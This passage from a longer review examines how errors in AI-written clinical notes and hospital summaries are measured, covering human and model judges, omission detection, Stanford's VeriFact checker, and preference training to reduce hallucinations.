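Human reviewers also differ in what they count. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer and often used scoring rules the researchers had devised themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

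NHS England's guidance requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but it does not set a standard for measuring it. One vendor reported errors in 24.4% of its notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% of the same notes when unaided clinicians did. When a hospital compares two vendors' published rates, any difference may therefore reflect how each vendor defines an error.

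A fairer comparison would run both products on the same consultations and apply the same rule to each. This need not be expensive, since the model calls for the main audit cost about $530. But a sample of 115 notes is too small to separate two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points. The ranking can also depend on the rule. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates that the judges upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

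### Why audits disagree about omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the upheld findings, compared with between 54% and 86% of all errors in three earlier studies with human reviewers.

The strict rule accounts for much of the gap. The judges upheld 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A judge can confirm a fabrication by searching the transcript and finding no support for it. To confirm an omission, the judge also has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and that decision is easy to dispute.

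The team had GPT-5.5 re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. It attributed 17 rejections to the fact being unimportant and 10 to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. Under this rule, a penicillin allergy that appears in the patient's history but not in the allergy list counts as recorded, even though a doctor who checks only the list before prescribing would miss it. Model judges are also poor at noticing what a note leaves out, so the first search may have missed some omissions.

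The results are closer when measured as a share of notes. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported an omission in 18% of them. This is weak confirmation, because the two studies used very different methods and both may have missed many omissions.

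### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. Most of the difference between that rate and the 31.3% of notes with errors comes from counting sentences instead of whole notes.

Their 450 notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, a 29-sentence note would have about a 65% chance (0.9853²⁹) of containing no hallucinations, so about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

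Hallucinations are not independent, however, because a muddled consultation or a bad prompt can produce several in one note. The 191 hallucinated sentences would appear in 42% of the notes if each fell in a different note, but in only about 4% if they came ten to a note.

The results do show clustering, with one of the 18 experiments producing 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. Treating that experiment separately lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%, and clustering within the other experiments would lower it further. The errors in the newer audit also cluster. If its roughly 265 distinct errors were scattered at random over the 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would contain at least one, but the actual figure is 31.3%.

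The similarity between these converted figures and the 31.3% is a coincidence. Asgari and colleagues counted minor hallucinations and no omissions, while Fox and colleagues counted hallucinations and omissions but dropped candidates that the model had rated unimportant. The 1.47% also averages results from good and bad prompts, and one of the experiments used notes written by clinicians.

The same conversion gives very different results for other kinds of error in the same data.

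| What counts as an error | Number found | Notes with at least one, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 17% |
| All hallucinations | 191 | 35% |
| Major omissions | 286 | 47% |
| All omissions | 1,712 | 98% |

The omission rate of 3.45% has a different base, the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Consultations averaged about 110 sentences, so this rate means nearly four omissions per note.

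### What better prompts achieved

The purpose of the 18 experiments was to improve the notes by changing the instructions to GPT-4. Each experiment covered 25 consultations.

The largest improvement came in a series of notes with a fixed structure, which the team designed for electronic health records. The first version had 61 major omissions. The team then fixed the headings and added writing rules, such as including every important negative finding, giving the dose and frequency of each drug, and stating whether the patient had allergies. The final version had no major omissions, and minor omissions fell from 130 to 54. Hallucinations fell only from four to three.

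In another comparison, a revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one, though the drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. The new prompt let the model mark the status of a medical problem as "unknown" if the transcript did not make it clear. The commercial scribes did not abstain in this way when they invented names.

The notes were much worse when the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote each note from that list. Hallucinations rose from 9 with an ordinary structured prompt to 54, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. This may be because errors in the list pass into the note, and writing the note can add more.

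The team worked for the company whose prompts it was improving, and it revised those prompts after seeing the errors in earlier experiments. The final prompts may therefore work better on these consultations than on new ones. Even so, the drop from 61 major omissions to none is too large to dismiss, and the team achieved it without changing the model.

### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

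Doctors routinely write down things that nobody said aloud, such as medical terms for what a patient described or a likely diagnosis. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that many evaluations wrongly count this as hallucination in AI-generated notes. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, so a lower error rate is in their interest.

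A model judge checked AI-written notes for 100 anonymized consultations under two rules. Under the first, it flagged every claim that the transcript did not explicitly support, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. Under the second, it accepted paraphrases and any medically reasonable inference, and the rate was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

In their main example, a patient has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers, almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for the bacterium that causes many ulcers. The doctor never diagnoses an ulcer, but the note lists "peptic ulcer disease" as a diagnosis. The literal judge flagged this, and the second judge accepted it.

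Some of the literal judge's other objections were wrong. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because nobody had used the word "emesis" (vomiting). Correcting such mistakes makes the measurement more accurate, however much inference one thinks a note should be allowed. The second judge could also look up medical terms and check a claim against facts from every section, which the first could not. So allowing more inference does not explain the whole fall from 35.2% to 9.1%.

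The ulcer is a harder case, because a note without a working diagnosis is less useful and a colleague could probably guess what the doctor had in mind. But the doctor was still waiting for a test result. The paper's scheme gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an acceptable inference, whereas the note dropped the "likely" and so presented the model's guess as the doctor's diagnosis.

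The second judge also accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" as standard care. The doctor had not mentioned a referral, so the line is a false record of what the doctor decided, even if it is good medical advice. When scribes in Ontario added referrals that nobody had discussed, the evaluators counted them as fabrications. This note also gives the patient's age as 54, which does not appear in the transcript but may have come from elsewhere. It turns 15 years of smoking into "15 pack-year history", which assumes a pack a day.

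The second judge's match with the human annotators is weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can each flag about 10% of claims but disagree about which ones. The paper doesn't report how often the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

This dispute does little to explain the errors in the larger audit. Under the strict instruction, the judges had to accept justified clinical inference and paraphrase, and they still upheld an error in nearly a third of notes. Recording an aspirin allergy when the answer was inaudible, for example, is not a reasonable inference.

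### How notes by humans compare

The larger audit had no human notes for comparison, so it can't show whether AI scribes make more errors than physicians. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician notes using recordings of 97 real outpatient visits. Physicians and the AI scribe each wrote a note from the same recording, and two reviewers assessed both notes without knowing which was which. The reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

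The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone because the same reviewers applied the same rule to both. Physicians may have invented things in 20% of their notes, or the reviewers may have counted some ordinary inferences as hallucinations. Despite the errors, the reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39%. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but less concise.

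The study came from Suki AI, which makes the scribe. The physicians had not attended the visits, so they could not draw on their own observations or memories. They may also have had more time than a doctor between appointments. Only one physician per specialty wrote the notes, so an unusually careful or careless writer could shift the results.

The comparison of 11 scribes with human note-takers that Sorin and Klang cite was independent of vendors and less favorable to AI. Reddy and colleagues ran it for the US Veterans Health Administration, using five simulated visits. The 18 human note-takers included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician reports that each visit had three human notes and six raters scored every note.

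The raters scored ten aspects of quality from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 50 points, rather than counting errors. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives the results for three of the visits.

| Simulated visit | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain, with doctor and patient in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 |

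In the other two visits, which involved accented speech, the human notes also scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only three human notes per visit, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Across all five visits, HealthDay (2026) reports that the AI notes lagged most in thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5. Palm and colleagues, however, had found AI notes more thorough than human ones.

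Both studies used versions of the same questionnaire, which is not always reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which pairs of raters used it to score 220 emergency department notes, and the two raters' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). But unreliable scoring is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for back pain. The human writers heard the same background noise and still produced good notes, so a hospital with noisy clinics should test AI scribes on noisy recordings before buying one.

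## VeriFact: checking a hospital summary against the patient's record

A hospital summary is harder to check than the note of a single consultation, which an auditor can compare with one transcript. The summary's source is everything that doctors, nurses and radiologists wrote about the patient, often dozens of notes. VeriFact, a system from Stanford University, searches those notes for facts relevant to each statement in the summary, and a model then judges whether they support it. The latest version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. But most statements in a summary are correct, so a checker can agree this often and still miss many of the errors.

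### Counting shared words

Before model judges, researchers mostly scored a machine-written summary by comparing its words with those of a summary that a person had written. The best-known score of this kind is ROUGE. Take two invented sentences:

- A doctor writes: "There is no fluid around the left lung."
- A model writes: "There is fluid around the left lung."

The model's sentence means the opposite, but it contains seven of the doctor's eight words (a recall of 88%) and no others (a precision of 100%). The two numbers are usually combined by taking their harmonic mean, which here is 93%. A correct paraphrase, "The left pleural space is clear", shares only "the", "left" and "is" with the doctor's sentence and scores 43%. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on writing and checking discharge summaries, lists ROUGE among several automatic measures that often miss clinical nuance.

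Using ROUGE also means assuming that the human summary is right. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the audit of 565 notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The UK notes averaged 10.7 and the US notes 7.1, and more than half of all discrepancies in the UK notes were missing facts. These averages depend on how strictly discrepancies are counted, but a model that copied such a note perfectly would also copy its errors.

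### Scoring entailment

Entailment scoring was an attempt to measure meaning instead of wording. A small language model reads the source and one sentence of the summary, then estimates the probabilities that the source implies the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The summary's entailment score is the average probability of implication across all its sentences. This method needs no human-written summary for comparison, and a good scorer should detect a missing "no".

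*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used it on summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 trials for three audiences (doctors, patients and insurers), for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams then gave the models ten related research abstracts per trial and had them write all 1,800 summaries again. The abstracts were chosen partly with a knowledge graph (a database that links drugs and diseases to the papers that mention them).

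The average entailment score rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about one more sentence in 77. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but with 1,800 pairs of summaries, a test can detect a difference too small for any reader to notice. The pairs were also not independent, since nine summaries of each trial shared the same trial record and the same ten abstracts.

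The entailment score also probably didn't measure faithfulness well. One annotator graded 51 of the original summaries by hand on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average grade of 1.55 out of 3. Those grades barely correlated with the entailment scores (−0.06), so the scores did not help identify which summaries contained unsupported claims.

Williams's explanation is that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score if it does not contradict the record. But a good entailment model should label such a claim "neither", so the problem may lie with this particular scorer. Its average scores for the three models were only 0.16, 0.17 and 0.25, which suggests that it gave low scores to many sentences that the trial record supported. A sample of 51 summaries could also have been too small to detect a weak correlation.

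### How VeriFact works

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, used a much larger model as the judge and gave it only the relevant parts of the record. One of their examples is a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The AI-written summary of his stay includes the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." (Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.) VeriFact checks it in five steps:

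1. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits the summary into single claims. This sentence becomes two, one about the vasopressors and one about the breathing tube. The whole summary becomes 30.
2. The same model splits the patient's other notes into facts in the same way. Each fact keeps its date and the type of note it came from.
3. A smaller model turns every claim and fact into a vector, a long list of numbers. Statements with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the software can find relevant facts even if they use different words. A parallel search looks for matching words.
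4. Another model, the reranker, reads the claim alongside each fact from the search and scores how relevant the fact is. The software keeps the best ones, up to 50.
5. Llama reads the claim with those facts and chooses a label. "Supported" means that the facts fully support the claim. "Not supported" means that they contradict it or support only part of it. "Not addressed" means that they do not mention it. The model also writes a short explanation.

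According to several nursing notes found by the search, staff had intubated the man for a procedure and removed the breathing tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge labeled the claim "not supported". The man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube, so a word search would have found both parts of the claim, but the claim wrongly connected them. That error could lead a later doctor to believe that the infection had left him unable to breathe unaided.

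The judge accepted 27 of the other 29 claims. It labeled the patient's vomiting "not addressed", and it labeled his cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle) "not supported" because the retrieved facts listed other heart problems but not that one. "Not addressed" seems to fit the cardiomyopathy better under the system's definitions.

The judge can also draw medical inferences. In one example from its instructions, a heart that pumps out only 23% of its blood per beat supports the claim of "severe cardiac disease". Another example describes a long-term blood sugar reading (HbA1c) of 6.8% as normal, although the usual threshold for diabetes is 6.5%. The verdict in that example is still reasonable, because the claim was that the patient's diabetes was poorly controlled.

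### Where splitting and searching go wrong

A claim can become false when the software splits a sentence. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The software produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, even though a heart ultrasound doesn't examine the eye.

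Models differ in how well they split text into claims. *FactEHR* compared several models on a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes. Google's Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact uses a model from the Llama family. If the splitter drops a claim from the summary, no later step will check it.

Whole sentences avoid some of these problems but create others. A sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, but the judge has to give it a single label. Doctors also write fragments, questions and instructions, which are neither true nor false. In the human-written summaries, 19.8% of sentences had a problem of this kind, compared with 0.4% of the claims that Llama extracted from the same text.

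The number of retrieved facts had the largest effect on VeriFact's results. In the best set-up for single claims, agreement with clinicians was 70.9% with five facts and 88.8% with 50. A judge given too few facts will reject true claims because the evidence is missing. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the team's hardware allowed. Searching only the notes from the current admission, instead of the whole record, lowered agreement from 88.8% to 83.6%.

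### The comparison with clinicians

The test used the records of 100 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the hospital stay, the doctor's original and a new one by Llama. The team split each summary both into single claims and into sentences, for a total of 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labeled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The labeling took the group 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The team treated the majority label as correct. Other physicians decided the label for the 478 statements on which all three clinicians chose different labels.

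| Text | Two clinicians agreed with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Human-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

VeriFact and the average clinician have almost the same result on single claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this task, but they compare the 92.7%, which is for sentences, with the 88.5%, which is for single claims.

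The columns also measure different things. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician. Suppose there are only two labels and each clinician independently chooses the right one 94% of the time. Two clinicians then agree on about 89% of statements (0.94² + 0.06²), close to the real figure for single claims. The majority of three is right about 99% of the time, so a fourth clinician would agree with it on about 93% of statements. By that standard, VeriFact's 88.8% is below an average clinician's score. The same calculation for sentences gives a clinician about 90%, and VeriFact still scores higher. These are only rough estimates, because real clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same difficult statements.

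The medical journal NEJM AI published a revised version of the study in December 2025. The accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from newer AI judges, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports the new agreement rate as 93.2%, again compared with the clinicians' 88.5%.

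Fox and colleagues report that the 93.2% is for the best configuration, with a margin of error from 92.3% to 94.0%. That range is too narrow for a figure based on the AI-written sentences, since a typical summary had only eight, so the figure probably refers to single claims. If so, the newer VeriFact is about as good as the hypothetical fourth clinician. However, the dataset lists 54 configurations, and choosing the best one after seeing the results makes the figure slightly too high.

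### How high agreement can hide missed errors

Suppose that a set of summaries contains 1,000 statements, 70 of them unsupported. Three imaginary checkers review them.

| Checker | Unsupported statements caught | Supported statements wrongly flagged | Agreement with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 70 | 0 of 930 | 93% |
| Catches half of the errors | 35 of 70 | 35 of 930 | 93% |
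| Catches nine in ten | 63 of 70 | 63 of 930 | 93% |

All three have the same overall agreement, but the first is useless and the third would greatly help a busy doctor. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know what share of the unsupported statements a checker catches and how many of its warnings are false. Chung and colleagues attribute VeriFact's results to its ability to recognize supported statements. It was worse at telling "not supported" from "not addressed". In one of the best configurations, it never labeled an AI-written sentence "not addressed".

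Clinicians also had trouble with these labels. At least one clinician chose "not supported" for 3,402 of the statements, and on those, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, depending on the type of text. Some drop was inevitable because this group excludes every statement that all three clinicians had approved, but agreement was still very low. If every statement in the group had split the clinicians two to one, average agreement would have been about a third, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees in such a split. By calculation from the published numbers, all three clinicians chose "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of the 3,402 statements.

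The reference answers are therefore least reliable for the statements that matter most. If VeriFact approves a statement that two of three clinicians rejected, it may have missed an error, or it may have agreed with the third clinician for good reasons.

Some verdicts also depend on the order in which the judge sees the facts, which should not matter. One claim said that a patient became confused after taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search found seven facts, including one that he had taken the wrong pill and two that gave an infection as the cause of his confusion. When the facts were sorted by relevance, the judge labeled the claim "not supported" because of the infection. When they were sorted by time, it labeled the claim "supported" because of the note that he had taken the wrong pill, although that note did not mention any effect on his mental state. On average,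 the order made little difference to agreement, but a doctor deciding about this patient would still get a verdict that depended on it.

### When judges disagree with each other

Researchers use models as judges because they are fast and can match human ratings of overall quality. *Artificial Authority* describes one that rated summaries of patient records on nine aspects, such as accuracy and organization. Its ratings agreed closely with clinicians' ratings (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

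Different judges can give very different results. GPT-5.5, for example, found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five fairly small open models scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, averaged 2.08 times the mean of all five models, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for informational harm, such as factual errors, averaged 0.40 times the mean. The paper also cites an earlier study in which different model judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although each was consistent with itself.

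The paper uses the median of the five judges' scores, which limits the influence of a single extreme judge but cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share. One of the judges, Ministral-14B, also wrote the answers the panel graded.

Clearer instructions may help more. In the work on omissions, Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the clinical importance of the same details. Agreement between the models was 0.18, where 0 is again chance. Two models given written grading rules reached 0.66, but this was a different pair of models grading different details, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement.

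### Wrong and incomplete records

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so a summary that repeats false content from an old note will pass. Even if a doctor corrected the error later, the search can still retrieve the old note. Copying could make this worse because the software removes duplicate facts only when their wording is identical. Slightly different versions of one error could take up several of the 50 places and look like independent confirmation.

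Missing notes cause the opposite problem, where the judge rejects true statements. The test records were mostly intensive care notes, along with heart and radiology reports. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had also seen notes from other wards and talked to patients and colleagues, so much of what they wrote had no support in the notes VeriFact could search. This is one reason for the low agreement on human-written text. Combining "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label raised agreement to about 79%, still well below the result for AI-written text.

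Hospitals would face the same difficulty if doctors edited AI drafts before the check. A doctor might add something the patient had just told them, and VeriFact would flag it. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to fall in that case. If a patient is new to the hospital and has almost no record, VeriFact could label most of a correct summary "not addressed". The label covers both hallucinations and genuine new information, and only someone who knows the patient can tell them apart.

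### Finding what a summary leaves out

VeriFact checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot detect omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether model judges can find them if asked to look. They repaired 112 consultation notes to include the important facts from the transcripts, then used 495 altered copies with one error each. A fact was missing from 293 copies, and something was added or changed in the other 202. A judge scored each altered copy and the repaired note it came from, and the researchers measured how often the altered copy got the lower score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

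Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and changes, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The task would be even harder in a hospital, where the judge would not have a perfect copy for comparison. When the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a single note was accurate and complete, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. When it gave a score out of ten, the best version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is hardly better than chance.

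Changing the instructions had a limited effect. The instructions for one judge, which the team's company uses in its product, included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes under every version of the instructions. Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers made little difference.

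This is likely because an omission leaves nothing in the note to examine. To catch a missing allergy, a judge must first determine that the note should mention it.

The team therefore tried a method much like VeriFact in reverse. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then looks for each fact in the note. A crude version listed about 62 facts per consultation and wrongly flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no normal note includes that much. A more selective version first graded the facts by clinical importance. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, and identified the missing fact. Another version put the whole procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, at about a tenth of the cost.

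If 150 out of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact and these rates held, the results would be as follows.

| Method | Incomplete notes caught | Incomplete notes missed | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list of facts | 37 | 113 | 23 |
| Single prompt | 55 | 95 | 53 |

Both methods would miss most of the omissions, and about half of the single prompt's warnings would be false.

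The ordinary judges may have done poorly partly because the researchers did not let them reason before answering, to keep costs and delays realistic. When the researchers allowed reasoning with one of the prompts, its score on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67. A judge from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning could not be turned off, had no list of facts but caught about 20% of the notes with an omission and flagged fewer than 4% of the complete ones. More reasoning or a better model might therefore close some of the gap.

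The test may also favor the new method, because the researchers built the answer key in a similar way, by listing facts from the transcripts. As a check, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the best ordinary judge disagreed with the method that used a separate list. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which and sided with the list method every time, but was also one of the paper's authors.

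Neither new method worked well for facts that should appear in two places in a note. In one example, the researchers deleted a critical finding from the examination section but left a mention of it in the doctor's conclusions, and nothing in the study flagged the omission.

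## Training a summarizer to prefer supported statements

A system like VeriFact checks a summary after a model has written it, but developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model to make fewer errors. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of the model that VeriFact used. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in the model's summaries before the training and 15 after it. The whole drop came from invented details, while statements that contradicted the record were as common as before.

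### How an error becomes a training example

The model's task was to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions, a paragraph in plain language for the patient to take home. The accounts came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized hospital records. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a summary.
2. A detector marks the parts that the source does not support.
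3. The model gets the source and the marked summary and writes a new version. Its instructions are to remove or correct unsupported text, to keep marked text that turns out to be accurate, and to add any clinically important fact that is missing.
4. The detector checks the new version, and the model revises again until the detector marks nothing or the rounds run out.
5. The original and the revised summary become a training pair, with the revised one labeled as better. No human has to label anything.

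The first four steps can also improve a summary on their own, without changing the model. The team tested this separately.

They tried two detectors. The first, MedCAT, finds the medical terms in both texts and links each to an entry in an ontology, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share an entry, so swapping one for the other doesn't count as a mismatch. A concept that appears in only one of the texts is suspicious. But a statement and its denial contain the same concepts, so comparing concepts is not enough to catch a reversal.

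The other detector is a language model prompted with a list of error types: unsupported facts of nine kinds (conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, words and "other"), facts that contradict the source, and facts that contradict general medical knowledge, such as telling a patient to keep driving after a seizure. The model marks the shortest stretch of text that is wrong. For example, if the record mentions a switch to a different oral drug, the model should mark only "oxycodone" in "we transitioned you to oral oxycodone". Routine advice, such as taking medication as prescribed, doesn't need support.

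### The preference loss

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better summary in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Seethakantha and colleagues name the method without printing its formula. The standard loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

- **x** is the source, together with the instruction to summarize it.
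- **y₊** is the preferred summary (the revised one), and **y₋** is the rejected summary (the original).
- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training would write summary y for source x.
- **π₀(y|x)** is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
- **β** is a positive number that developers choose. A higher value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
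- **σ(z)** is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.

Training adjusts the model to lower the average of L over all pairs.

In an invented example, a patient had pneumonia, received antibiotics, and needs a chest X-ray in six weeks. The original summary is "You were admitted with pneumonia. We gave you antibiotics. An ultrasound of your leg was negative." Nobody did an ultrasound, so the revised summary has only the first two sentences. With β at 0.1, the loss could change as follows.

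| Stage | Probability of the revised summary, compared with the start | Probability of the original summary, compared with the start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Same | Same | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 2 times | 1/100 | 0.46 |
| Another possible result | 1/2 | 1/1,000 | 0.43 |

The last row has the lowest loss even though the revised summary has become less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two summaries, so training can lower it mainly by making the bad summary less likely.

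Both summaries begin with the same two sentences, whose probabilities cancel out in the formula. The training therefore acts where the summaries diverge. After "We gave you antibiotics", it makes the model less likely to add the ultrasound sentence and more likely to end the summary. Neither version mentions the X-ray, so this pair can't teach the model to include it. If the revision had added the X-ray, the same formula would have rewarded that too.

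### What the clinicians found

Two clinicians marked the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which system had written it, and the team resolved their disagreements. Clinicians also scored the summaries for quality. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions of the source | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
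| Original model | 29 | 8 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Trained to imitate doctors' discharge instructions | 57 | 7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 22 | 5 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Preference training on pairs made with MedCAT | 15 | 8 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

The paper doesn't report how many summaries were tested, so these counts can't be turned into error rates. The counts are also small. If hallucinations occurred independently, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 29 to 15 about 5% of the time, and a gap as large as 29 to 22 about 40% of the time. The paper's table labels the detector-based results as the "best" of their kind, so they probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

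Training reduced hallucinations in two smaller models, from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. A single clinician counted them for both models. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, had 36 hallucinations without any special training. It may have written longer summaries, with more room for error, but the paper doesn't give their length.

Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7 after preference training, while contradictions stayed at 8. Revision left only one contradiction with the same detector, MedCAT, and two without a detector, so MedCAT's weakness with reversals doesn't seem to be the reason. Rereading the source seems to remove contradictions, and the trained model writes its summary in one pass. With so few errors, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

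The most obvious approach, training the model on instructions that doctors had written, produced the worst result. Hallucinations nearly doubled, an increase too large to attribute to chance. As in the VeriFact test, the doctors had used details that were not in the model's source. A model trained to imitate them learns to include such details, but it has to invent them because it lacks the doctors' information.

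### Whether medical training helps

The available comparisons do not show that models trained on medical text are safer than general ones. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on medical questions. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones.

The Med-HALT benchmark tests reasoning and memory more than faithfulness to a record. In some tasks the model has to recognize that every option is wrong or that a question is nonsense. In others it has to give a paper's title from its ID number in PubMed, a database of medical research. A model could be bad at this and still summarize a patient's record well.

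The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of medical training from the effects of model age and size. In the first version of the study, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all built on Meta's Llama. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, which were the strongest models of their time. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it.

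A more recent comparison found little difference between a medical model and a general model of the same size. In *AgenticSum*, Piya and Beheshti (2026) had a model judge rate summaries of hospital records for hallucination, from 1 (none) to 5 (major fabrications). The medical model, MedAlpaca 7B, scored 2.21, and the general model, Mistral 7B, scored 2.19. MedAlpaca did slightly better on factual consistency, with 3.96 against 3.82. Both models are old, and the judge was a small model.

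Training can still help if it rewards supported statements. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025. Specialized training reduced hallucinations by 15% to 25%, and methods in which a model checks and revises its own answer improved factual accuracy by 20% to 35%. These ranges combine results from very different tests, and Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of the studies as high quality.

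Kim and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced a model's hallucinations in most comparisons. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so the added sentence probably matters less now.

General models also differ greatly from one another. In another part of the study, seven annotators with medical expertise checked what five general models wrote about 20 published case reports. When asked to put events in order, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6%, compared with 0.25% for o1. Both models are now out of date, and the annotators often disagreed about the type of error (their agreement was 0.27, where 1 is perfect). For example, one annotator marked a missing gastric bypass operation as a hallucination, although it is an omission.

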